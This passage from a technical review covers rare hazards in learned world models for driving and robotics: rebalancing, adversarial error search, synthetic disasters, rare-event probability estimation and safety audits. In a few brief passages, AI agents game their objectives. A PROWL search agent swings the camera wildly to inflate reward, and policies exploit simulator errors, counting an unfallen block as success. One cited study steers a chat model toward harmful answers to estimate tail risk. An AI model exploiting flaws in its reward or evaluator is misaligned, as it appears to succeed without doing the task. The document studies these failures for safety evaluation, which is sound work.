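That advice may not apply to a JEPA. The image encoders were trained with class labels, which taught them to separate rare classes from common ones. A latent predictive objective has no such labels, and its regulariser makes rare features hard to store. In an original calculation, oversampling a hazard from 0.01% to 9.1% of frames reduces the value of an on/off hazard feature, when the hazard is present, from 100 standard deviations above the mean to about 3.2. Nearly every batch of 128 frames would also contain the hazard, so the feature would vary within the batches used to compute the regulariser. Oversampling while training the encoder could therefore help, at least for persistent hazards like the overturned lorry, but this needs testing.

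Repeating a rare example 1,000 times gives it more weight but adds no variety. *Balancing Representations by Identifying and Generating Under-represented Data* (Laitenberger, Kataoka and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adds variety by finding images in sparse parts of an encoder's latent space, generating variations of them and continuing training on the larger dataset. The method needs no labels and had the best average over seven recognition tasks among the methods compared. The tests used still images, so they don't show whether a model predicts what happens next.

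The evidence that rebalancing makes predicted probabilities less accurate is stronger. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of a popular method for creating artificial rare examples, describes a test of 1,566 medical prediction models in which resampling made the models overestimate risk and generally didn't improve how they ranked patients by risk. None of the 71 empirical studies the review collected reported whether the predicted probabilities were accurate.

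SMOTE creates new examples by interpolating between real ones. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested whether the output correction also works for these. On five datasets, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies was 0.090 without the correction and 0.096 with it. Fitting a new probability scale to real held-out data reduced the gap to 0.026. Liu argues that the correction assumes only the frequency of the rare class has changed, whereas SMOTE also changes what rare examples look like. The tests used tabular data and decision trees, with at most 70 common cases per rare one, so the numbers won't carry over to world models. But the same assumption fails for any generated disaster that differs from real ones.

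### TailWorld: holding the number of rare examples fixed

Even if a model has enough rare examples, a much more common pattern may override them. Xiao, Bao and colleagues (2026) built the TailWorld benchmark to test this in *World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence*. In its simulated scenes, two objects collide, such as a disc and a movable pillar. Hidden rules determine how bouncy the collision is and how the objects' masses compare, but the objects look the same whatever the rules are.

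The model first gets a demonstration video of a collision under the current rule. It then observes half a second of a new scene, before any collision, and predicts the next five seconds. The benchmark contains two futures for each new scene, one under the demonstrated rule and one under a rule that was common in training. The observed half-second is identical in both, so only the demonstration shows which future is correct. If a prediction is wrong, the researchers can check whether it moved towards the common future.

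Rare rules always make up 5% of training samples, so the expected number of rare examples stays constant. Common rules make up 5%, 20% or 80% of samples, which is 1, 4 or 16 times the rare share. As the common share grows, the share left for the remaining rules falls from 90% to 15%, and this loss of variety could also hurt performance.

Xiao and colleagues plot an example in which MaNGO, one of the stronger existing methods, applies the common rule after the collision even though the demonstration showed the rare one. Cosmos, a large pretrained video model, also predicts the collision incorrectly.

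Their own method, RIFT, treats frequency as a separate setting. It stores a description of each rule from training and calculates a cost E for how badly each one explains the demonstration, after allowing it to adjust slightly. It then picks the rule e that minimises

E_e − τ log n_e,

where n_e is the number of times the rule appeared in training. A rare rule beats a common one only if its cost is lower by more than τ log(n_common / n_rare). At 16 to 1 and τ = 1, the required advantage is 2.8. At τ = 0 frequency has no influence, and the rule that best explains the video wins. Developers can change τ without retraining.

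| Average position error, in metres | RIFT | Best other trained method | Cosmos, not fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, over five seconds | 0.090 | 0.177 | 0.438 |
| 2D, at the end | 0.139 | 0.349 | 0.640 |
| 3D, over five seconds | 0.099 | 0.177 | 0.587 |
| 3D, at the end | 0.121 | 0.326 | 0.757 |

RIFT roughly halves the average error across all the test tasks, but this average doesn't isolate the gain on rare rules. TailWorld is a small collision benchmark in which "rare" means 5%, and RIFT works with object positions rather than a JEPA's latent states.

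Lowering τ makes sense when the evidence is clear, but an event's true frequency matters most when the sensor data are ambiguous. Without a demonstration, RIFT did worse than the other methods, and with a full one the choice of τ mattered less. A driver who can't tell black ice from wet asphalt is like a model without a demonstration. With τ = 0, a model would treat ice and water as equally likely explanations, even on a summer afternoon.

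### PROWL: searching for the model's mistakes

Oversampling requires the developer to know which recordings matter. Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026), in *PROWL*, instead train a second agent to find situations that the world model predicts badly. They tested this on a video world model of the game Minecraft with 1.3 billion parameters:

1. The search agent plays the real game for one episode.
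2. The world model predicts what the agent's actions will lead to, and the system compares this with what happened in the game.
3. The agent receives a reward for large prediction errors, and a buffer keeps the 256 highest-scoring episodes.
4. After every 24 episodes, the world model trains on a mixture of half buffer episodes and half human recordings.
5. The system scores the buffer again, so that episodes the model has learned to predict lose priority.

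An agent rewarded only for the world model's errors can find useless ones. The researchers therefore add a penalty for behaving differently from a reference agent that learned from videos of human players. The penalty is the KL divergence, which measures how far the two agents' action probabilities differ. With a weak penalty, the agent learned to swing the camera around wildly, which produced large errors but taught the world model little about the game.

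Further training might help even without the search, so the researchers gave another copy of the model the same amount of training on episodes played by the reference agent. They then tested all versions on 300 clips of human players doing three tasks that weren't in the original training data:

| | Original model | More training, reference agent | More training, search agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion error, all clips | 28.2 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
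| Motion error, hardest 10% | 37.1 | 31.6 | 29.4 |
| Latent error, all clips | 0.651 | 0.645 | 0.629 |
| Latent error, hardest 10% | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.903 |

On the hardest clips, the search reduced motion error by 7% compared with the same amount of ordinary extra training. More than two-thirds of the total improvement came from the extra training. On 27 combinations of actions that appeared only in the search agent's episodes, the search reduced motion error by 9%. These results come from one run per setting, all in Minecraft.

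The method is hard to apply to catastrophes because it needs the real outcome of every episode, which is harmless in a game but would mean crashing real cars. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) trained policies to exploit errors in the world model, ran them on a real humanoid robot and retrained the model on the results. It repeated this for seven rounds, which shows that a similar loop is feasible on physical robots when failures do little damage.

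The search also depends on detecting errors, which PROWL measures in pixels and with a frozen image encoder. A search based on a JEPA's own latent error would miss any hazard that its encoder had dropped.

Keeping the episodes with the largest errors in the buffer can distort probabilities, because it selects episodes partly by outcome. If a car runs a stop sign once in 10,000 times, the buffer will tend to keep that episode. Trying unusual actions doesn't cause this distortion, since the model still learns what follows each action.

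### Generated disasters

Developers can generate synthetic recordings of an event when no real ones exist and staging it is too dangerous. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) announced a simulator built on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind. The simulator produces camera images and lidar, the laser measurements that Waymo's cars use for depth. Engineers can control it with text, a road layout or driving actions. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture and a broken-down truck blocking the road.

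Waymo argues that a simulator trained only on its own fleet's data would be limited to what the fleet has experienced, while Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied collection of videos. The broader training data is probably a real advantage, since the weather models apparently learned about storms from other regions. But a generated disaster can look realistic and still unfold incorrectly, and Waymo's announcement shows examples without reporting a test of this. In the flooded street, a car might stall, float or drive through, depending on the depth of the water. If the generator usually shows cars driving through, a model trained on its videos will learn to predict that driving through floods is safe.

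A model can't learn what a collision looks like from generated videos that leave collisions out, as those from Vista and GEM usually did, and generating more videos from the same model doesn't fix the omission. A policy trained in a generated world may even learn to exploit its errors. *Rollback* (2026) gives the example of a block that stays upright when it should topple, which a search then counts as a success.

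A physics simulator such as CARLA calculates motion from equations, so two cars won't pass through each other just because crashes were rare in the training data. But the equations are simplified, and someone has to program each kind of hazard.

Developers can test a video generator by starting it just before a real accident and checking whether it reproduces the outcome, as the dashcam study did. This works for common types of collision, but few recordings exist of rarer events such as a tornado hitting a car. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), a review, warns that methods that steer a generator towards danger can produce implausible scenes, and that the field lacks standard tests of realism and of the effect on safety. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) recommends checking that each generated case is physically possible, has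 the right causes and improves the system that trains on it.

Even a perfectly realistic video of a crash doesn't show how often such crashes happen. An engineer who requests 1,000 synthetic flood videos is choosing how often floods appear in the training data, so the model needs a measured rate from another source.

Generated disasters are most useful for training the encoder, which mainly needs to learn what a flooded street looks like. They are riskier for training the predictor, which would also learn from them how a car behaves in deep water, because they may show that behavior incorrectly.

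## Estimating catastrophe probabilities with a learned world model

A planner needs the probability of a crash to evaluate a detour, and a developer needs it to decide whether a car is safe enough to release. One way to estimate it is to run many rollouts of a probabilistic world model and count the crashes. Rare events require too many rollouts for this to be practical, and statisticians have developed methods that need much less computation. But all these methods estimate the probability of a crash in the model, which can be very different from the probability on the road.

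### Counting crashes

If each of n independent rollouts ends in a crash with probability p, the share that crash is an estimate of p with standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative error:

√((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np).

Estimating the crash probability with a 10% error requires enough rollouts to expect about 100 crashes (np ≈ 100), however rare crashes are. For a one-in-a-million event, that means about 100 million rollouts. AD-E2E-JEPA's planner computes 256 rollouts in 0.8 seconds, so this would take more than three and a half days for a single starting situation.

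Estimating the rate of catastrophes takes even longer on real roads. Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016) calculate in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* that US drivers had one fatal crash per 99 million miles in 2013. Estimating that rate with a standard error of 10% would take about 10 billion miles of driving. Being 95% sure that the estimate is within 10% of the true rate would take nearly four times as many.

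### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws rare outcomes more often than they occur and corrects the estimate with weights. Let x be the random part of a rollout, such as how hard the car in front brakes, and let f be its probability density in the model. Let 1_A(x) be 1 if x leads to a crash and 0 otherwise. For another density g,

p = ∫ 1_A(x) f(x) dx = ∫ 1_A(x) [f(x)/g(x)] g(x) dx.

The second integral is an average over samples from the proposal g, so one can estimate it by drawing x from g and counting each crash as w(x) = f(x)/g(x) instead of 1. If a hazard has a probability of one in 10,000 and the proposal produces it in one rollout in ten, each occurrence counts as 0.001, and the average is 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001. The estimate is correct on average as long as g can produce every crash that f can.

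Suppose x follows a standard Gaussian and the car crashes when x exceeds 4.75, which has a probability of about one in a million. Moving the proposal's mean to 4.75 puts half the samples in the crash region. Their weights are

w(x) = exp(−4.75x + 4.75²/2).

Write a for 4.75 and Q(a) for the chance that a standard Gaussian exceeds a. The variance of one weighted sample, divided by p², is

e^(a²) Q(2a)/Q(a)² − 1 ≈ 5.4.

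The squared relative error is this number divided by n, so an error of 10% takes 5.4/0.01 ≈ 540 samples instead of 100 million.

Moving the mean further doesn't help. With a mean of 7, the same accuracy takes about 6,400 samples, because few of them land just above 4.75, where most of the crash probability lies. The ideal proposal is f restricted to the crashes and rescaled to add up to 1. Every sample would then have weight p, so a single sample would be enough, but constructing this proposal requires already knowing p.

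### A confident underestimate

Now let x be the strength of a crosswind, positive from the left and negative from the right, and suppose the car crashes if x is above 4.75 or below −4. Wind from the right causes most of the crashes, about 32 in a million. An engineer who thinks only of wind from the left moves the proposal's mean to 4.75 as before. The chance that a sample then falls below −4 is about one in 10¹⁸, so in practice none does. These figures, like the other Gaussian examples here, are original calculations:

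| | Crash above 4.75 only | Crash above 4.75 or below −4 |
|---|---|---|
| True probability | 1 in a million | 33 in a million |
| Typical estimate from 540 samples | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Apparent relative error | 10% | 10% |

The estimate is still correct on average, because the one sample in 10¹⁸ would have a weight above 10¹³, but someone with 540 samples will almost certainly not draw it. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of this in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*. When the proposal covers only one of two such regions, the estimate is very probably close to that region's probability alone, and the apparent error stays small.

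Standard checks don't reliably catch the problem. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, show that the number of samples needed is roughly exp(D), where D is the KL divergence from the proposal to the model's distribution of crashes. That is about 5 samples for the first column of the table (before allowing for the desired accuracy) and about 3 × 10¹⁷ for the second. But calculating D requires knowing where the crashes are. They also prove that the usual practice of stopping once the estimated variance is small can end sampling far too early.

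Their suggested alternative, checking whether one sample dominates the total weight, doesn't help here either. The check flags both columns when applied to all the samples, although the first estimate is fine, and flags neither when applied only to the crashes.

The remedy is a proposal that covers both sides. With half the samples drawn from a Gaussian centred on 4.75 and half from one centred on −4, about 940 samples are enough to estimate the total probability with an error of 10%. When nobody knows where all the crashes are, Arief and colleagues train a classifier to outline a region that contains every crash, then place part of the proposal at each locally most likely point in that region. This gives an upper bound on the probability. Their guarantee assumes that conditions more extreme than those that cause a crash also cause one, which holds for wind in each direction but not for every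 hazard. For example, a car that enters a junction faster may get across before the other car arrives.

### Choosing a proposal with the cross-entropy method

LeWorldModel's planner uses the cross-entropy method to find cheap plans, and much the same search can find a proposal:

1. Draw samples from the current proposal, starting with the model's own distribution.
2. Keep the 10% that come closest to a crash.
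3. Weight them by f/g and fit a new proposal to them.
4. Once at least 10% of the samples crash, fit the final proposal to all the crashes.

The proposal fitted in each round is the member of a chosen family, such as Gaussians with different means, with the smallest KL divergence from that round's ideal proposal. With many samples, the mean in the one-sided example moves from 0 to 1.8, 3.3, 4.8 and finally 4.9.

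The search can do no better than the best distribution in its family. A single Gaussian with fixed spread can't cover wind from both sides. In the crosswind example, the search would probably move towards the right-hand wind and miss only 3% of the crash probability. If the two sides were equally likely, it could settle on one side and miss half of the crash probability.

### Multilevel splitting

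Importance sampling also needs the ratio f/g, which can be hard to calculate for a large generative model. Multilevel splitting, or subset simulation, avoids this by breaking a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If A₁, A₂ and so on are stages on the way to the crash A, with each stage contained in the one before, then

P(A) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(A | A_(L−1)).

The stages could be a time to collision below three seconds, then two, then one. In the Gaussian example, thresholds of 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75 give six stages, each with a probability of 10% given the one before. The algorithm runs N rollouts, keeps the 10% that get furthest, copies them until there are N again, and continues the copies with fresh randomness. It then multiplies the shares that reached each stage.

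If the samples at each stage were independent, each stage would add about 9/N to the squared relative error. Six stages would add 54/N, so a relative error of 10% would require N = 5,400 samples per stage, or about 32,000 in total. Copies share part of their history, so the real number is higher. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a one-in-100,000 event requires about 100,000 samples, compared with ten million for plain counting.

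Splitting helps more with rare events that develop gradually than with those that happen without warning, because it reduces computation only when a score shows which rollouts are getting closer to a crash. A car drifting out of its lane passes through intermediate stages that a score can measure. If a driver runs a stop sign with no earlier indication, the algorithm has no basis for choosing which rollouts to copy.

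Wang and colleagues calculate the score from learned latent states instead of designing it by hand. Their method requires failures and ordinary cases to occupy distinguishable regions of the latent space, so the score misses the same failures as a latent safety filter.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Extreme-value theory estimates the probability of events more extreme than any in the sample. Let X measure how dangerous a situation is, for instance one divided by the time to collision. Above a high enough threshold u, the tails of many distributions follow approximately the same formula, the generalised Pareto distribution:

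P(X > u + y | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ and shape ξ come from fitting the values above u. When ξ is 0, the right-hand side becomes exp(−y/σ), and when ξ is negative, the tail ends at a finite maximum.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 rollouts exceed u, the fitted scale is 1, and a crash happens at u + 10:

| Shape ξ | Estimated probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 in 2.2 million |
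| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 |

With 100 values above the threshold, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so the same data are compatible with all three rows.

The formula also assumes that the values are independent, that conditions stay the same, and that the same mechanism produces near misses and disasters. The last assumption is the most doubtful for catastrophes. For example, a car driving through a flood slows steadily as the water gets deeper, until it floats and the mechanism changes. Gupta and Deo (2026), in *An Extreme Value Perspective on Learning Stress Laws*, combine extreme-value theory with generative models and warn that their method may fail when the mechanism changes from one level to the next. Extrapolating from braking records to harder braking is therefore reasonable, but those records contain no information about how often lorries overturn.

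### Planning for the worst 1%

A planner can give rare disasters extra weight by minimising conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. First define VaR_α, the value at risk, as the smallest cost that outcomes exceed with a probability of at most 1 − α. Then

CVaR_α = (1/(1 − α)) ∫ VaR_s ds, for s from α to 1.

Take a plan that costs 1,000 with probability 0.001 and nothing otherwise. Its mean cost is 1. Crashes make up a tenth of the worst 1% of outcomes, so the 99% CVaR is 0.1 × 1,000 = 100. (Gupta and Deo define CVaR as the expected cost given that the cost is at least VaR. That is the same for continuous costs, but in this example VaR is 0, so it would give the ordinary mean.)

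Suppose a detour avoids the risk at a certain cost of 10:

| Crash probability in the model | Mean cost | 99% CVaR | Choice using the mean | Choice using CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (correct) | 1 | 100 | Drive on | Detour |
| 0.00001 | 0.01 | 1 | Drive on | Drive on |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Drive on | Drive on |

If every crash has the same loss and the probability of a crash is below 1%, the 99% CVaR is 100 times the mean loss. Risk-averse planning with CVaR can therefore compensate for a model that moderately underestimates the risk, but not for one that gives a crash zero probability, because the CVaR is then also zero. Even a planner that considered only the worst outcome in the model would drive on if the model omitted the crash.

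### The model's probability and the world's

Let p_W be the probability of a crash in the world, p_M its probability in the model, and p̂ the estimate. The total error is

p_W − p̂ = (p_W − p_M) + (p_M − p̂).

More rollouts, a better proposal or more stages reduce only the second bracket, which is also all that the usual error bars cover. The first bracket is the gap between the model and the world, and running the simulation longer does not change it.

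If the model can't produce the crash, 1_A(x) f(x) is 0 for every x. Every weighted sample is then 0, whatever the proposal, so reweighting can't recover the event. Splitting fails too, because no rollout reaches the final stage. Extreme-value theory can return a positive probability, but only by assuming that the model's near misses lead to a crash the model has never produced.

The first bracket can easily be the larger one. Suppose a model predicts only 9% of real collisions, as Vista did half a second before impact, and predicts no false ones. A collision risk of 100 in a million on the road would then be 9 in a million in the model. Importance sampling could estimate the model's risk to within 1%, but the real risk would still be about 11 times higher than the estimate.

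Robot world models have similar gaps. *Beyond the Happy Path* (2026) found that when a robot's contact with an object fails, pretrained models predict the result barely better than a forecast in which nothing moves. Training on simulated failures improved their predictions on videos of real failures. Comparing failure rates may not reveal such errors. *WorldFailBench* (2026) runs the same robot policies in a world model and in a reference environment (a conventional simulator or a real robot). In one example, the robot failed while placing an object, but the model predicted a failure while carrying it. Each counts as one failure, so p_M can equal p_W even when the model predicts the wrong kind of failure.

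The sampling methods themselves work on neural networks. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated how often a chat model gives a harmful answer to a particular query. They used a copy of the model steered towards harmful answers as the proposal distribution, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 with 500 samples. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied splitting to the internal activations of small language models to estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion. Importance sampling over input text often returned 0 for the lowest of these probabilities.

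In Angell and colleagues' study, the language model is itself the system whose failures matter, so the first bracket does not apply. A world model only stands in for the real system, such as a road or a robot. Parulekar and Liu's method introduces a separate error because it samples activations from a fitted distribution instead of the true one.

### Letting the learned model guide better simulations

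One way to reduce the gap is to use the learned model only to decide which simulations to run, and let a more trustworthy simulator determine what happens in them. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, did this for week-long heatwaves in France and the US Midwest. They trained an AI weather model on 100 years of output from PlaSim, a physics-based climate model, and used it to guide splitting in PlaSim itself:

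1. They started 400 PlaSim runs on 2 July from slightly different conditions.
2. At five-day intervals, the AI model made 100 forecasts from each run of the temperature in the first week of August. The average forecast was the run's score.
3. Once the runs had drifted apart, the algorithm tended to copy those with high scores and stop those with low ones. It perturbed the runs slightly so that identical copies would diverge.
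4. Each run had a weight that corrected for this selection, as in importance sampling.

Every heatwave in the final sample therefore came from the physics model. If the AI model scores a run badly, the estimate gets noisier, but the weights keep it correct on average. The researchers could check the results because PlaSim is fast enough to run 50,000 times directly:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
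| 400 ordinary PlaSim runs | Accurate up to about a 50-year heatwave |
| 400 runs, splitting guided by the current temperature | Levels off beyond about a 100-year heatwave |
| Extreme-value fit to 400 runs | Range includes the right answer but is up to four times as wide as with AI guidance |
| 50,000 runs of the AI model alone | Wrong even for heatwaves expected every decade or so |
| 400 PlaSim runs, splitting guided by the AI model | Accurate up to a 50,000-year heatwave |

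The fourth row is the most relevant to world models. The AI model gave the wrong probabilities but ranked the runs well enough to find the heatwaves. For France, its own estimate was right for heatwaves expected about once in 2,000 years, but only because its curve crossed the true one there, so checking only that level would have made the model look reliable.

For a 10,000-year heatwave, AI guidance was generally more than 100 times as efficient as ordinary runs. For the precision of the probability estimate for France, however, the gain peaked at a factor of 25 and fell to 10 for the rarest events. Lancelin and colleagues didn't test how well PlaSim's heatwaves match real ones, so the result corrects the AI model's departures from PlaSim but leaves any differences between PlaSim and the atmosphere.

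A learned model that can't rank runs isn't useful even for guiding splitting. In *World Models Dream of Success*, the released Cosmos Policy model predicted success for 79% of 484 failed attempts in one set of simulated tasks. It gave a random success a higher value than a random failure 49.7% of the time, which is about chance. Splitting guided by those values would have copied runs almost at random. Training on executed failures raised the 49.7% to 74%, which might be enough to reduce the amount of simulation needed.

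### Using real data for the probabilities

Recorded behaviour can also supply the density f. Zhao and colleagues did this for cars that cut in front of an automated car. They took 403,581 lane changes recorded on real roads, kept the 173,692 in which the gap between the cars was closing, and fitted distributions for the merging car's speed, the gap and the time to collision. The cross-entropy method then found a proposal in which dangerous lane changes were more frequent, and the weights converted the simulated crash rate to the rate for ordinary driving. A thousand simulated miles exposed the car to as many challenging situations as 2 to 20 million miles of real driving.

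The frequency of dangerous lane changes thus came from measurements rather than from a learned simulator. Errors can still come from the simulated car's response and the fitted distributions. Zhao and colleagues treated the gap between cars and the time to collision as independent at a given speed. If very short gaps and very short times to collision occur together more often than independence implies, the estimated crash rate is too low. A follow-up, *An Accelerated Testing Approach for Automated Vehicles with Background Traffic* (2017), uses joint distributions instead. Zhao and colleagues also suggest staging the selected scenarios on a test track with a real car.

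A developer could combine these ideas to correct a learned world model. Suppose the model flags some situations as likely crashes, and a high-fidelity simulator or a test track shows what really happens in a sample of them. Then

p_W = P(flag) × P(crash | flag) + P(no flag) × P(crash | no flag).

Suppose the model flags one situation in 1,000, and 50 of 1,000 flagged situations end in a real crash. The first term is then 0.001 × 0.05, or 50 in a million, with an error of about 14%. The second term is much harder to estimate. If 10,000 unflagged situations produce no crashes, the 95% upper limit is about 3 in 10,000, or 300 in a million. The true total could therefore be from about 50 to 350 in a million. Reducing the second term's limit to 50 in a million would take 60,000 unflagged situations without a crash.

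Wang and colleagues write the same correction as P(flag) × precision / recall. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real failures, and a few high-fidelity runs are enough to measure it and correct for false alarms. Recall is the share of real failures that the model flags. Measuring it requires a sample of failures that doesn't depend on the model's flags, so the developer still has to count crashes directly to account for those the model doesn't predict.

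## Auditing a planning agent for hazards it cannot represent

An audit has to look directly for the crashes a model leaves out, because an estimated crash rate doesn't show which ones are missing. It should check, in this order, whether the latent state separates hazards from safe situations, whether rollouts predict the harm, and whether the planner avoids it. If the encoder has dropped a hazard, the later checks will usually fail too, and a better predictor or cost function won't fix those failures.

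### Probing the latent state

The basic test of an encoder is a linear probe, which the auditor trains on frames with and without the hazard and tests on frames from other episodes. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so splitting one episode between training and testing would inflate the score. The score should be balanced accuracy, which gives hazard frames and safe frames equal weight, so a probe that labels every frame safe gets only 50%. The score is less precise when there are few independent hazards. With only 20, its standard error can be about 6 percentage points, so a score of 60% is hard to tell from guessing.

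The auditor also has to choose what to probe for. Maes and colleagues trained probes on LeWorldModel's latent states for a robot arm that moves a cube. The probe's estimates correlated with the true values at 0.997 for the cube's position but only 0.06 for its rotation, and a nonlinear probe reached only 0.16 for rotation. An auditor who checked only position would have passed this encoder. Part of the problem may be the camera images, since a plain cube looks the same after a quarter turn. Training a classifier on the raw images, as described earlier, would help show whether the images lack the rotation or the encoder drops it.

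### States that the encoder has merged

Mootz and colleagues used a more direct test. In their maze, a planner steers a ball past a block that sits in a different place in each episode. An action consists of five pushes, and it is a hazard if the ball touches the block or a wall during the pushes or the braking that follows. They built 600 pairs of scenes. The two scenes in each pair had the same ball, goal and action, and differed only in the block's position, so that the action was a hazard in one and safe in the other.

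If the two scenes of a pair have the same latent state, a filter that uses only the latent state and the action makes the same decision in both, so it must be wrong about one of them. In the test, the filter that used the world model's latent state refused the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116.

Latent states are rarely exactly equal in real data, so Mootz and colleagues group similar latent states and actions into cells. They define the overlap as the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazard. Here is a small invented example:

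| Cell | Safe transitions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 15 | 4 |
| D | 5 | 5 |

Cells B, C and D contain 50 of the 100 safe transitions, so the overlap is 50%. A filter that makes one decision per cell must reject all three cells to block every recorded hazard, which also rejects half of the safe actions. If it accepted cell B, it would reject only 20% of the safe actions but miss one in ten recorded hazards.

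The overlap limits only filters that make one decision per cell, and a trained classifier can be more precise. The overlap also depends on how finely one divides the latent space. For the world model in the maze, it was 96–97% with 100 latent cells and 84–86% with 200. If a dataset contains only one hazard, that hazard can affect only one cell, so the overlap may be low even when the encoder is useless. Scene pairs avoid this problem because the auditor can stage as many as the test needs.

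### Where to use the safety labels

Mootz and colleagues compared three ways of building a filter from the same safety labels: training a classifier on the world model's existing latent state, adding the labels to the world model's own training, and training a separate encoder on the labels alone. They set each filter's threshold to accept about 2% of hazards and used the same planner throughout.

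| | Classifier on existing latent state | Labels in world-model training | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Scene pairs separated | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards caused by the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |
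| Episodes ending in a wall contact | 1% | 0% | 6% |
| Episodes ending in a block contact | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but 37% of episodes ended in contact with a wall and 11% in contact with a block.

The first filter met its 2% target overall but accepted 15% of the hazards that the block caused. Wall contacts dominate the average, and the ball's position and speed are enough to predict most of them because the walls never move. An audit should therefore report a separate miss rate for each kind of hazard.

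The separate encoder is clearly the best of the three here, though it allowed more wall contacts than the others. It also learned to represent the block from labels that recorded only whether an action ended in a contact. But the test used one maze and one world model, and 17% of the recorded transitions were hazards. A safety encoder might not learn a hazard that appears in one transition in 10,000.

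### Replaying recorded failures

If the latent state contains the hazard, the auditor can next check whether the model predicts the hazard's consequences. The auditor can replay recorded failures from several starting times with the agent's recorded actions, as *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* did with collisions. A good model should predict more of the collisions as the starting time gets closer to impact. The auditor also needs similar recordings that ended safely, to measure false alarms.

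A JEPA doesn't generate video that people can label, so the auditor needs a classifier that detects contact from latent states. Running it on both encoded real frames and predicted states helps locate the problem. If it detects contact only in the encoded real frames, the predictor has probably lost that information, though a classifier trained only on real frames may also fail on predicted states.

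Replays are harder to interpret when the hazard is unpredictable, because the auditor has selected the recordings by their outcome. If drivers run a stop sign once in 10,000 approaches and give no warning, a perfect model should assign that outcome a probability of one in 10,000, even on a replay of an approach where it happened. To test the probability, the auditor has to replay all the approaches and compare the predicted frequency with the real one. Measuring the real frequency to within about 10% would take around a million approaches. Too low a probability is therefore the hardest of the four senses of erasure to detect.

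### Why average prediction error misleads

A low average prediction error can't replace these tests, because a planner depends on the differences between actions. Min and colleagues restore a simulator to the same state, try K different action sequences, and compare each real outcome zⱼ with the prediction pⱼ. With p̄ and z̄ as the averages over the K sequences, the error splits into two parts:

(1/K) Σⱼ ‖pⱼ − zⱼ‖² = ‖p̄ − z̄‖² + (1/K) Σⱼ ‖(pⱼ − p̄) − (zⱼ − z̄)‖².

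The first part is an error that all actions share, and the second is the error in the differences between them.

Suppose braking leads to a danger level of 0 and driving on leads to 10. Model A predicts 5 for both, so its average squared error is 25. Model B predicts 10 for braking and 20 for driving on, so its error is 100. Despite its larger error, model B is more useful for planning because it correctly ranks braking as safer, whereas model A rates both actions the same.

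Min and colleagues measured both the shared error and the differences in error in 16 combinations of model and task, none of which involved rare hazards. The shared error was larger in 14. In six of those 14, correcting only the differences led to better choices than correcting only the shared error, even though it left more total error. But in a separate study of LeWorldModel, correcting the shared error helped more on two tasks, so an auditor should measure both.

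The most extreme example is a version of LeWorldModel trained without its anti-collapse regulariser. Its latent states collapsed, which reduced the prediction error by four orders of magnitude, but planning success fell on every task.

### Adaptive stress testing

A planner can pass every replay and still fail in a situation that nobody has recorded. Adaptive stress testing searches for such situations by training an adversary against the agent. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes an adversary that chooses disturbances at each step, such as a gust of wind or another vehicle's movement, and a simulator that computes the result. The adversary is rewarded for causing a failure and for using likely disturbances. In an early application, researchers used the method to find the most likely ways for a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance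 system to fail.

If the disturbances x₁, …, x_T are independent, the search looks for the failure with the highest value of

log P(x₁) + … + log P(x_T).

For example, a pedestrian might cause a collision with one sudden leap that has a probability of one in a million, or with three hesitant steps that each have a probability of 5%. The three steps together have a probability of about one in 8,000, so the search ranks them higher. The search gives developers a plausible failure to fix first, but estimating the total probability of failure requires other methods, such as importance sampling.

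The simulator has to contain the hazard for a search to find it. *DreamTest* (2026) reduces the computation needed for the search by replacing the simulator with a world model, learned from the agent's training log, that estimates whether each test configuration will end in failure. That may be a good way to decide which tests to run first. But if the world model leaves out a hazard, the search will tend to miss the tests that would reveal it, so the auditor should also run some tests for which the model predicts no failure.

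### BasinLens: searching for bad predictions

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Where World Models Break*, search for situations in which the world model itself predicts badly. Their main test used LeWorldModel on Push-T, where an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a goal. They listed 12,016 valid starting layouts for the agent, block and goal, and allowed each search to test up to 64 of them. Their method, BasinLens, works as follows:

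1. Test three random layouts. Each test consists of eight runs, and the score is the average of the four largest prediction errors.
2. Fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the score of untested layouts and how uncertain each estimate is.
3. Collect new candidates from two sources: layouts with a high or uncertain estimate, and layouts that differ from one of the four worst so far in a single coordinate.
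4. Test the most promising candidate and repeat from step 2.
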